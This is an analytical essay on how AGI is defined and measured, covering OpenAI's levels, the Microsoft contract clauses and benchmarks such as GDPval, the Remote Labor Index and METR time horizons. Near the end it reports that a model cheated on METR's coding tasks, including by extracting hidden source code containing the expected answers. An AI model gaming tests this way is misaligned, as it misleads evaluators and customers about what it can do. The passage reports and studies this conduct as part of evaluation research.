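The phrase "several days" is unclear in the definition of Agents. A simple script that checks a website every hour for a week has acted on its user's behalf for several days, so it meets Bloomberg's description. In October 2024, Altman instead described agents as doing the equivalent of several days of human effort. The script doesn't meet his description, but a system that takes an hour to finish a job that would take a person three days does, even though it fails Bloomberg's. Neither description sets the share of jobs an agent must complete correctly.

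"Can aid in invention" has no pass mark either. Search engines and calculators aid invention. Bloomberg's version is more demanding, since the AI must come up with innovations itself, but it doesn't specify how new or useful an innovation must be. One person could accept a slightly better recipe for glue, while another could require a cure for a disease.

OpenAI's last stage is an AI that can do the work of an organization, but OpenAI did not specify what kind of organization or how well the AI must do the work. The organization could be a corner shop or a national tax authority. Many new businesses fail within a few years, and an AI that did the work of one of them would still have done the work of an organization. If the organization has to deliver parcels or mend roofs, the AI also needs a body, which Morris and colleagues deliberately left out of their requirements.

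None of the stages comes with a test or a rule for interpreting the result. In July 2024, OpenAI's executives simply told their staff which stage the company had reached.

### Where AGI sits on the ladder

OpenAI built the scale to track progress toward AGI, but AGI is not one of the stages. Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* whether the company would claim AGI at Organizations, at Innovators or at an unlisted sixth stage. The answer mattered commercially because OpenAI's board decided when the company had AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology.

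Altman's remarks in October 2024 suggest that he places AGI above the Agents stage, though he did not commit to this. In the transcript published by Latent Space, an AI podcast, he predicted that most of his audience would still not call a capable agent AGI, "though maybe some of you would". He called the ability to speed up scientific discovery a very important part of having an AGI. This suggests that AGI would begin at Innovators, one stage below Organizations, so a system could count as AGI without being able to do a whole company's work.

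### How OpenAI has used the stages

By September 2024, Altman was describing the scale as a sequence. At a T-Mobile investor event, he said that models able to work through a problem before answering would make agents possible, and that agents would lead to systems that innovate, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*.

Weeks later, at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2024, he made the first claim that a level had been reached. "We clearly got to level two", he said, with o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. He cited its impressive performance on cognitive tasks but no particular test, and he did not mention people with doctorates.

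A video commentary from that week, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), called the claim defensible because it had become easier to devise a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than the reverse. That argument replaces the doctorate holder with an educated adult. The commentary also reported that o1-preview, the version then available, scored 7.7 percent on SciCode, a set of research programming problems, but set the score aside as better suited to judging Innovators. Someone who expected people with doctorates to solve such problems could have used the same score to argue that o1 was not a Reasoner.

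At the same conference, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, predicted that 2025 would be the big year for agents. On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser to do tasks for users. Altman called it "our first agent" in the launch video (transcribed in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator*, 2025). An unsigned web page, *OpenAI Unveils 'Operator'*, quotes him as adding that it was the company's entry into the third stage, but the quotation reads like a translation.

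Operator took actions. During the demonstration, it filled a grocery basket and looked for a restaurant table, asking for confirmation before it booked anything. Its errands lasted minutes, not days. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the underlying model scored 38.1 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for people. Operator met OpenAI's brief wording for Agents but fell well short of Bloomberg's description. OpenAI integrated Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025, according to an update to its *Introducing Operator* (2025).

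OpenAI did not mention its stages when it made its largest claims of 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with the slogan quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and three days later it announced progress in automating its own research. Altman had already said in October 2024 that most people, looking back, would probably not agree on when AGI had arrived.

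### Human-level AI or superintelligence

Some critics object that the upper stages describe superintelligence, although OpenAI offered the scale as a measure of progress toward AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains, and says it could come from thinking faster, thinking better or combining many smaller minds. An AI that does the work of an organization looks like a combination of many minds, and an AI that produces new inventions looks like a mind that thinks better. By this argument even a Reasoner might qualify, since it solves doctorate-level problems much faster than a person does.

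The objection is weakest for Reasoners, because being faster at one kind of task does not make a machine generally superior to people. It is not much stronger for Innovators, because people invent things every day, and a machine that does the same has only matched them.

The last stage, an AI that can do the work of an organization, is harder to classify. Its wording doesn't require superintelligence. A twenty-person accounting firm does more than any one accountant could, but it does so with ordinary accountants, so an AI that only equalled the firm would not greatly outperform existing human groups. But a developer with one such system could run thousands of copies day and night, limited mainly by its computers. A system that could do the work of a large and varied organization would therefore probably soon amount to a superintelligence, though how soon depends on which organization OpenAI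 had in mind.

### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman set a more specific target of having an AI research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, said the company had met this target "according to our measurements". OpenAI's intern is an AI that handles well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

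This is a better definition than any of the five stages because it gives a kind of task, a rough length and a person whose working time sets that length. It still has no list of tasks, no required success rate and no limit on how much direction the human may give. Direction could mean correcting an agent every hour, or writing a paragraph of instructions on Monday and reading the result on Thursday.

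OpenAI reported that by mid-August, the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth of users used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its supply of computing had also grown. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor.

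Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that last figure as more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but OpenAI had measured the agents' running time rather than their output. With an eight-hour workday, 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours of running time. An agent that spends an afternoon on a dead end adds as much to that total as one that spends the afternoon solving the problem.

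The success rates are more directly relevant to the definition. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, with difficulty estimated by how long each task would take a person. Success generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But the classifier covered only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and researchers presumably give agents work they expect them to manage, so the success rate for all well-defined research tasks could be much lower.

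Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks take a person at most a working day, less than the few days in the definition. OpenAI also found that very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. Neither finding refutes the claim, because an intern works under direction and doesn't plan the laboratory's research. A sceptic and OpenAI could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether OpenAI had built an AI intern.

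People outside the company could check very little of this. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result. OpenAI described its methods in an appendix and admitted that they were preliminary, but it did not release the tasks or the records of the agents' work. Outsiders can test a released model on their own research problems, but if it fails, OpenAI can answer that its researchers use different tools or give better instructions.

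Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, suggested a simpler comparison before the announcement. He told The Information (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*) that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. This is one employee's preference, but it could be turned into a test by giving interns and the model the same fifty tasks and having outside researchers grade the results without knowing who did which. It would be possible to decide whether a model meets OpenAI's definition if the definition included a fixed list of tasks like this, a required success rate and a cap on interventions.

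OpenAI defines its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, more loosely. It describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), but gives no task length.

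## "Most economically valuable work", the profit figure and the expert panel

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI drew up its five stages six years later, and AGI is not one of them. Morris and colleagues see it as a strength that the Charter's definition does not depend on how a system works inside and that it uses economic value, which people already measure. But each phrase in the definition has several reasonable readings, some of which lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. For almost seven years this ambiguity was also a commercial problem, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

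### "Highly autonomous systems"

OpenAI did not specify how little supervision makes a system highly autonomous. It cannot have meant none, since few employees work without any. A partner reviews a junior lawyer's contracts, and a hospital audits its surgeons. A sensible standard would be that the system needs no more supervision than a competent person in the same job. Suppose, though, that a system prepares a company's tax return correctly every year, and an accountant spends ten minutes checking and signing it because the law requires a signature. Even under that standard, people could disagree about whether the system is autonomous, because it prepares the whole return but can't finish the job alone.

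The autonomy requirement clearly excludes AI that depends on a human worker. A coding assistant that lets one engineer do the work of three is worth a great deal of money, but it needs the engineer. AI of this kind could transform an industry without meeting OpenAI's definition.

The Charter also uses the plural "systems", while the 2019 contract with Microsoft refers to "a highly autonomous system". A hundred specialised programs, such as one for bookkeeping and another for translation, could meet the Charter's definition if together they outperformed people at most work. They would meet the contract's definition only if they counted as one system when another program assigns their tasks.

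### "Outperform humans"

For paid work, the obvious comparison group is the people who do that work for a living. This avoids some of the trouble with "skilled adults" in Google DeepMind's levels, but it doesn't specify whether the system must beat the typical worker or the best one.

"Outperform" also needs a measure. Suppose a consultant charges $400 for a market report, and a system writes a slightly better one using $2,000 worth of computing. The system is probably faster too, but the client would still hire the consultant. If cost counts, a system can become AGI without changing, because the same report may need only $300 of computing a few years later. If cost doesn't count, a laboratory could reach AGI with a system too expensive for anyone to use. Ignoring cost suits a definition of ability, but it fits poorly with the word "economically".

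A system can also be better on average but much worse on rare occasions. Many firms would prefer a bookkeeper who makes a small mistake every week to a program that makes none for two years and then pays every supplier twice.

### "Most economically valuable work"

Morris and colleagues found it unclear how large a share "most" means and how to count tasks. A definition based on economic value could also count jobs, hours or wages instead of tasks. In a hypothetical economy, 100 people work the same hours in four occupations. Each occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and an AI system outperforms people at some of them.

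| Occupation | People | Yearly pay | Tasks at which the system outperforms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 60 | $30,000 | 1 of 10 |
| Accountants | 10 | $80,000 | 9 of 10 |
| Programmers | 15 | $120,000 | 9 of 10 |
| Clerks | 15 | $40,000 | 10 of 10 |

The system outperforms people at 29 of the 40 tasks, nearly three quarters, but can do only one of the four jobs from start to finish. Those 29 tasks take up 44 percent of all working hours, because most people are care workers, but account for 62 percent of wages, because programmers earn four times as much as care workers. If "most" means more than half, the system is AGI by tasks or wages but not by jobs or hours, so people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

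Wages change once firms start using the system, which makes them an unstable measure of economic value, even though they seem the natural one. If employers respond by halving the pay of accountants, programmers and clerks, the system's share of wages falls from 62 percent to 49, and it no longer counts as AGI even though it is just as capable as before. A definition based on wages therefore has to use wages from a fixed date, and that date can't be too old. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work much faster, but nobody considers those machines generally intelligent.

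Because of the care workers, the result also depends heavily on whether physical work counts, which OpenAI's definition doesn't specify. Counting only the three desk occupations raises the share of hours in which the system outperforms people from 44 to 94 percent. In this economy, excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, would mean calling a system AGI when it can't do what most people do all day.

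Some valuable work is unpaid. A parent who looks after a child at home does much the same work as a nursery worker, but a count by wages includes only the nursery worker. Morris and colleagues write that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence are part of intelligence but may have no clear economic value. Other work is valuable partly because a person does it. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, and people still pay to watch grandmasters. Whether a program outperforms a grandmaster depends on whether the job is to win games or to attract an audience.

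### Able to do the work, or employed to do it

Morris and colleagues object that a definition based on economic value implicitly requires deployment, because a system produces that value only when people use it. If the definition depends on actual use, a change in the law on who may dispense medicine could decide whether a system that outperforms pharmacists counts toward AGI.

The objection is only partly right about the Charter. A system can outperform people in a trial, so OpenAI's wording does not strictly require that anyone employ it, and researchers can test systems on samples of paid work. Counting real use also has some merit, because customers who keep paying for a system have found out whether it copes with missing files, rude callers and changes of plan, which are hard to put into a test. But firms also decide whether to use a system for reasons unrelated to its ability, such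 as existing staff contracts or fear of lawsuits. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests that the two readings could be met decades apart.

### OpenAI's board as judge

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* quotes a later OpenAI statement that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

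The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement uses the Charter's definition almost word for word.

Microsoft had therefore agreed to let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights ended. OpenAI could reply that its board served the nonprofit's mission and not its shareholders. That would be a reason to trust the board's motives, but it would not help the board choose between counting hours and counting wages. In an economy like the one in the table, the board could have counted wages if it wanted to end the licence, or hours if it wanted to keep Microsoft's support, without misreading the contract in either case.

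### About $100 billion

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report on this undisclosed agreement by The Information, which relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The documents put the total at about $100 billion. This figure came from a cap on investors' returns and had no connection to any theory of intelligence.

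It is unclear whether the profit condition replaced the Charter's definition or was added to it. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems must both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and earn the required profit. The Information's phrase "only when" fits this version, since it makes the profit necessary without making it sufficient.

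Dan Hendrycks and colleagues object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The example defeats a definition based on profit alone, but a definition that also requires the product to outperform people at most work excludes the phone.

The combined version has the opposite fault, because it can exclude a system that is good enough. If three companies had equally capable systems, competition could push prices down toward the cost of computing, and none of them might ever earn $100 billion. A company that gave its system away would earn nothing from it. A mediocre chatbot that made $5 billion a year would reach the total in twenty years without improving. The figure is a much better measure of sales and market power than of ability.

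The profit figure gave the companies a condition that was close to decidable. Accountants can add up profits if they agree on details such as how to spread the cost of training a model over several years. But the condition referred to the "ability" to earn the profits, which is harder to verify than profits already earned. OpenAI was losing money when the report appeared and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. If it had claimed that its systems were able to earn $100 billion before they had done so, it would have been defending a forecast, and Microsoft could have produced a different one. Earning the money would have removed the doubt, but only after years of deployment, so the objection of Morris and colleagues applies more strongly to this condition than to the Charter.

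### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft, proposed a test involving much less money, in which an AI is given $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI.

Suleyman's test has a clear task and pass mark and needs no comparison group, but the test conditions need more work. A person would presumably have to open the bank account and sign the contracts, and testers would have to limit what else that person could do.

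The rule for interpreting the result also has to allow for luck. Someone who stakes $100,000 on a fair bet that pays $1 million wins one time in ten. If ten copies of a system each made such a bet, the chance that at least one would pass is about 65 percent. Requiring the same system to succeed in three separate attempts would reduce a gambler's chance of passing to one in a thousand.

Morris and colleagues like that the test uses a complex task with many steps that people value outside the laboratory. They also note that it is narrower than OpenAI's definition and that a system whose only goal is profit brings its own risks. A program that was good only at trading could pass, and so could one that committed fraud. Most people would fail the test, so failing it is weak evidence that a system is less capable than people.

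### The expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure on October 28, 2025. As OpenAI (2025) announced, the company would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. Several terms depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, as would the exclusive place of OpenAI's programming interface on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
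- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The companies did not publish the percentage, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gave as reportedly about 20 percent.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would run through 2032 and would now include models developed after AGI. The panel's decision therefore could not cut Microsoft off from the most valuable systems, as the board's decision once could have.

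The companies did not name the panel's members or publish a test. Transformer noted that it was unclear how verification would work or which definition the panel would use. It could have been the Charter's wording, the reported profit figure or something else. In February 2026, when new investors joined OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their terms had not changed. In a passage that Willison quotes, they said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were the same as before. They still did not publish the definition.

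A panel can end a dispute without making the definition decidable. Two experts who accepted the same evidence could vote differently, and an outsider with all the evidence could not predict the result. This may be good enough for a contract, since companies often use arbitrators to get an answer that neither side can reopen. Microsoft gained protection against a self-interested declaration by OpenAI, and OpenAI gained a verdict that would be harder for Microsoft to contest. But neither company could tell from a system's results when the payments would stop.

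Under the published terms, the panel could reject a declaration of AGI but could not make one. If a system had plainly outperformed people at most work and OpenAI had not declared AGI, the revenue share would have continued. OpenAI was more likely to declare too early than too late, because it stood to gain from a verified declaration.

The agreement did set numerical thresholds for a different purpose. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to computing thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The companies did not publish the thresholds, but two auditors who had them and the training records would almost certainly agree on whether a model had crossed one.

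### Dates instead of a definition

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, the companies announced an amended agreement in a statement that does not mention AGI. As Microsoft described the new terms, OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could serve its products on any company's cloud, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share.

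Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and *The Verge* drew the same conclusion. This inference is very probably correct, because the revenue share now ends on a date or at the cap and the exclusivity is gone. The one unresolved point is Microsoft's access to research methods, since the announcement covers only models and products.

The companies confirmed the cap but not the amount. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* repeats a figure that The Information got from one person and Reuters could not verify. If that figure and the 20 percent share are both right, OpenAI would reach the cap after about $190 billion of revenue. Like the reported $100 billion, the cap limits what an investor can receive, but no one has to declare AGI when it is reached.

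| Agreement | What would settle the matter | Published | Only reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board, using the Charter's definition | The board's role; the contract, as a trial exhibit in 2026 | |
| 2023 | Ability to earn the early investors' maximum profits | Nothing | The condition itself and the figure of about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An expert panel that verifies OpenAI's declaration | The panel's role and the rights that depended on it | The revenue share of about 20 percent |
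| April 2026 | Dates: 2030 for payments, 2032 for the licence | The dates and the existence of a cap | The cap of $38 billion |

Anyone can tell whether a date has passed, but a date measures nothing about AI. It suited the two companies because they needed to plan, and one of them was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI gave up the chance that a breakthrough would end its payments early. It also gave up the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of a commercial licence, because Microsoft may now use any model OpenAI develops through 2032, however capable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a slogan about an AGI era, no payment in the published terms depended on whether the slogan was true.

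The trial that revealed the 2019 contract did not depend on the meaning of AGI either. As closing arguments began, The Information reported that the concept had been present throughout the case but had not been discussed directly. The judge had told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". OpenAI has also begun to emphasise the term less. Altman published a new set of principles in April 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that they focus less on AGI than the Charter does and more on power and the present.

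OpenAI also promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. No fixed date can replace that condition. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Two forecasters, one counting wages and the other counting whole jobs, could agree about everything a rival's systems can do and still disagree by years about when the promise takes effect. OpenAI named no board, panel or sum of money to settle such a disagreement.

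## Tests of paid work as evidence for an economic definition

Since 2025, researchers have been able to check part of the Charter's definition directly, using tests built from work that people do for a living. Two of these tests cover a wide range of occupations: GDPval, built by OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, did at least as well as a human expert in 71 percent of comparisons on GDPval, but it completed 2.5 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

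### GDPval: one piece of work, compared blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. In each sector, it selects the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. A language model labeled each occupation's officially listed tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

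Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files, and the finished product an expert made in response. For example, an account manager prepares a price quote for medical equipment, and a supervisor at an investigation firm compiles a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

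To score a model, experts read the request and rank unlabelled pieces of work, including one by another human expert in the same occupation. OpenAI did this for 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and each comparison took a grader more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

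At the launch in autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its work rated as good as the expert's or better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reported that the top score had reached 74 percent by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50 percent and tied 21 percent.

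Later scores on the same tasks mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings, which turn head-to-head results into a single number for each model. In autumn 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder at 1857, a gap well within the margin of error. Brand and Burnham point out that this leaderboard leaves out the human work, so it can't measure how often a model matches an expert. The win-or-tie rates from early 2026 are therefore better evidence about the Charter's definition, even though they cover older models.

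Even those rates don't settle whether a model "outperforms" experts, because it is unclear whether ties should count. If only wins count, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting falls short, since it won half of its comparisons and not more. If ties count too, parity is above 50 percent. For example, two equally good experts who tied 21 percent of the time would each win 39.5 percent of comparisons, so each would win or tie about 60 percent. GPT-5.2 was above that level, and Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6 percent, was further below parity than a comparison with 50 percent suggests.

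An average win rate also hides how the wins are spread across tasks. A model with a 60 percent win rate might win 60 percent of the time on every task, and so outperform experts at everything, or it might always win on 60 percent of tasks and always lose on the rest. Patwardhan and colleagues found results between these extremes. For example, the best models approached parity with experts in government and retail, while all models did badly in some other sectors.

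### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects, judged as a client would

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, mostly bought projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed for clients, and kept 240 after several rounds of filtering. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the time and money it took. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200. One freelancer modelled a set of earbuds in 3D and made five animations of their features. Another arranged "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments.

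Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI passes a project if a majority of them judge that its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it. Its automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval. High agreement was easy to reach because almost all of the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97 percent of projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

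At launch in October 2025, the AI agent Manus scored highest, at 2.5 percent, and GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI work and missing parts in 36 percent, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Files were corrupt or empty in 18 percent. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and interactive charts.

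The index's results also depend on whether success is measured in projects or dollars. Manus passed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2 percent of what clients had paid for the whole set ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 passed more projects than GPT-5, but the projects it passed were worth less, $858 against $1,180. Those two models passed only four or five projects each, which is too few to show much about which is better, but two people with the same results could rank them differently.

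By July 2026 the rates had risen sharply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also lists 15.8 percent for Fable 5, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder reported 16.1 percent.

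Part of the sixfold rise comes from changes to the harness. According to Brand and Burnham, the original agents had one hour per project and little useful software. In 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate critic agent also reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for changes. The 2026 setup is a fairer measure of what the models can do, and the launch figures probably understated what the older models could do.

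### Why GPT-5.2 did well on one test and badly on the other

GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, while its Remote Labor Index score came from the medium setting. This difference in settings is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the scores. GPT-5 had a similar gap, with a success rate of about 39 percent on GDPval and 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

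The most important reason is probably that the two tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce a document or spreadsheet. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index have to be able to look at or listen to the result, so the index leans toward 3D models, video, design and audio, which current models handle much worse than text. A low score on the index is good evidence that an AI can't replace a freelance animator, but weaker evidence that it can't replace an accountant.

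Freelance projects also have more parts that must all be right than a typical GDPval task, which ends in a single file. If a project has ten parts and a model has an independent 80 percent chance of doing each one acceptably, it gets all ten right only about 11 percent of the time.

The length of the work seems to matter less than one might expect. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

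Both tests give the model all the context it needs, which makes them easier than a job but explains little of the gap between them. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 percent of their length, so that it had to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem. APEX-Agents, another benchmark that Brand and Burnham reviewed, mixes irrelevant files with the useful ones, as on an office computer. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30 percent. Its designers also made the tasks deliberately hard for models, so the irrelevant files may not be the main reason for the low score.

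The two tests also set different standards, and GDPval's is in one way stricter, because usable work can still lose a comparison with the expert's. When new raters reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic. Most of the others were acceptable but weaker than the expert's work, and in some cases the new raters preferred GPT-5's version. Counting usable work as a success would raise GPT-5's GDPval rate from 39 percent to roughly 80 percent. The Remote Labor Index requires work to be both acceptable to a client and as good as the freelancer's, so a looser standard would raise its scores too, by an unknown amount.

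The results also depend on how closely the judge inspects the work. In one architecture project, the client asked for a rendering of the actual design for a bathroom, but GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator. Its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape, as a client would discover on opening the file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that often failed to make such checks. The judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects, while human evaluators passed it on 6.25 percent.

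Finally, neither test includes a client who can ask for changes. A freelancer who misjudges the style of a logo can fix it after the client comments, but a model that makes the same mistake fails. The critic agent partly makes up for this, but it has no information beyond the brief. A test that allowed two rounds of comments would be closer to real freelance work and would probably give higher scores.

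### Time horizons, and what counts as success

Another way to measure work is by its length. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes at a given success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer and reports the length at which it would succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a person would need, so a model with a horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

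Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee, and a stricter one shortens the horizon a great deal. If the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, because the odds are four to one at an 80 percent success rate and even at 50 percent. METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon would be about 40 minutes on this assumption.

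The required success rate can also change which model ranks higher. For example, one model might have a 50 percent horizon of four hours, with odds of success that fall by a factor of about 1.4 each time task length doubles. Its 80 percent horizon would be only 15 minutes. A second model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours, whose odds halve with each doubling, would have an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes. An employer who can tolerate many failed attempts would prefer the first model, while one who needs reliable work would prefer the second.

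METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed that the result can depend even more on what counts as success. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
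|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if those attempts are left out and 70 percent if cheating counts as success, so it is above half only in the last case.

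Counting cheating as success is the least defensible choice, since a customer who ordered working software would not pay for a copied answer key. Counting it as failure is a good guide to what someone would get from the model as it is, but may underestimate what the model could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

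The choice would matter if someone used the horizon to check a definition. OpenAI's automated research intern is supposed to handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In eight-hour days, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, 71 hours is nearly nine days and 270 hours is almost 34 days. Two people with the same logs could therefore disagree about whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the required length, and they could also disagree about whether succeeding half the time is enough.

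Time horizons also can't be extended from coding to work in general. They are useful only if long tasks are harder for an AI than short ones, but the Center for AI Safety did not find this pattern in its freelance projects. An economic definition that required "a week's work" would therefore mean something quite different for programming than for animation.

### Doing the work and being used for it

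The Charter's definition also requires a system to be highly autonomous. GDPval bears on this by estimating how much time an expert would save by letting a model try a task, checking the result and redoing the task if the result wasn't good enough. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than an expert, but the expert spent an average of 109 minutes checking it, compared with 404 minutes to do the task alone. With a 39 percent success rate, the expected total was about 360 minutes, a speedup of only 12 percent. With GPT-4o, an older model, this process was slower than working alone.

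If every result needed the same check, even a model that never failed would make the expert less than four times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimate is somewhat unfair to the models, since checking gets quicker with practice and people usually review each other's work too. Still, the time spent checking explains how a model can beat experts in most comparisons but change a workplace little, since the gains depend on whether people trust it enough to stop checking.

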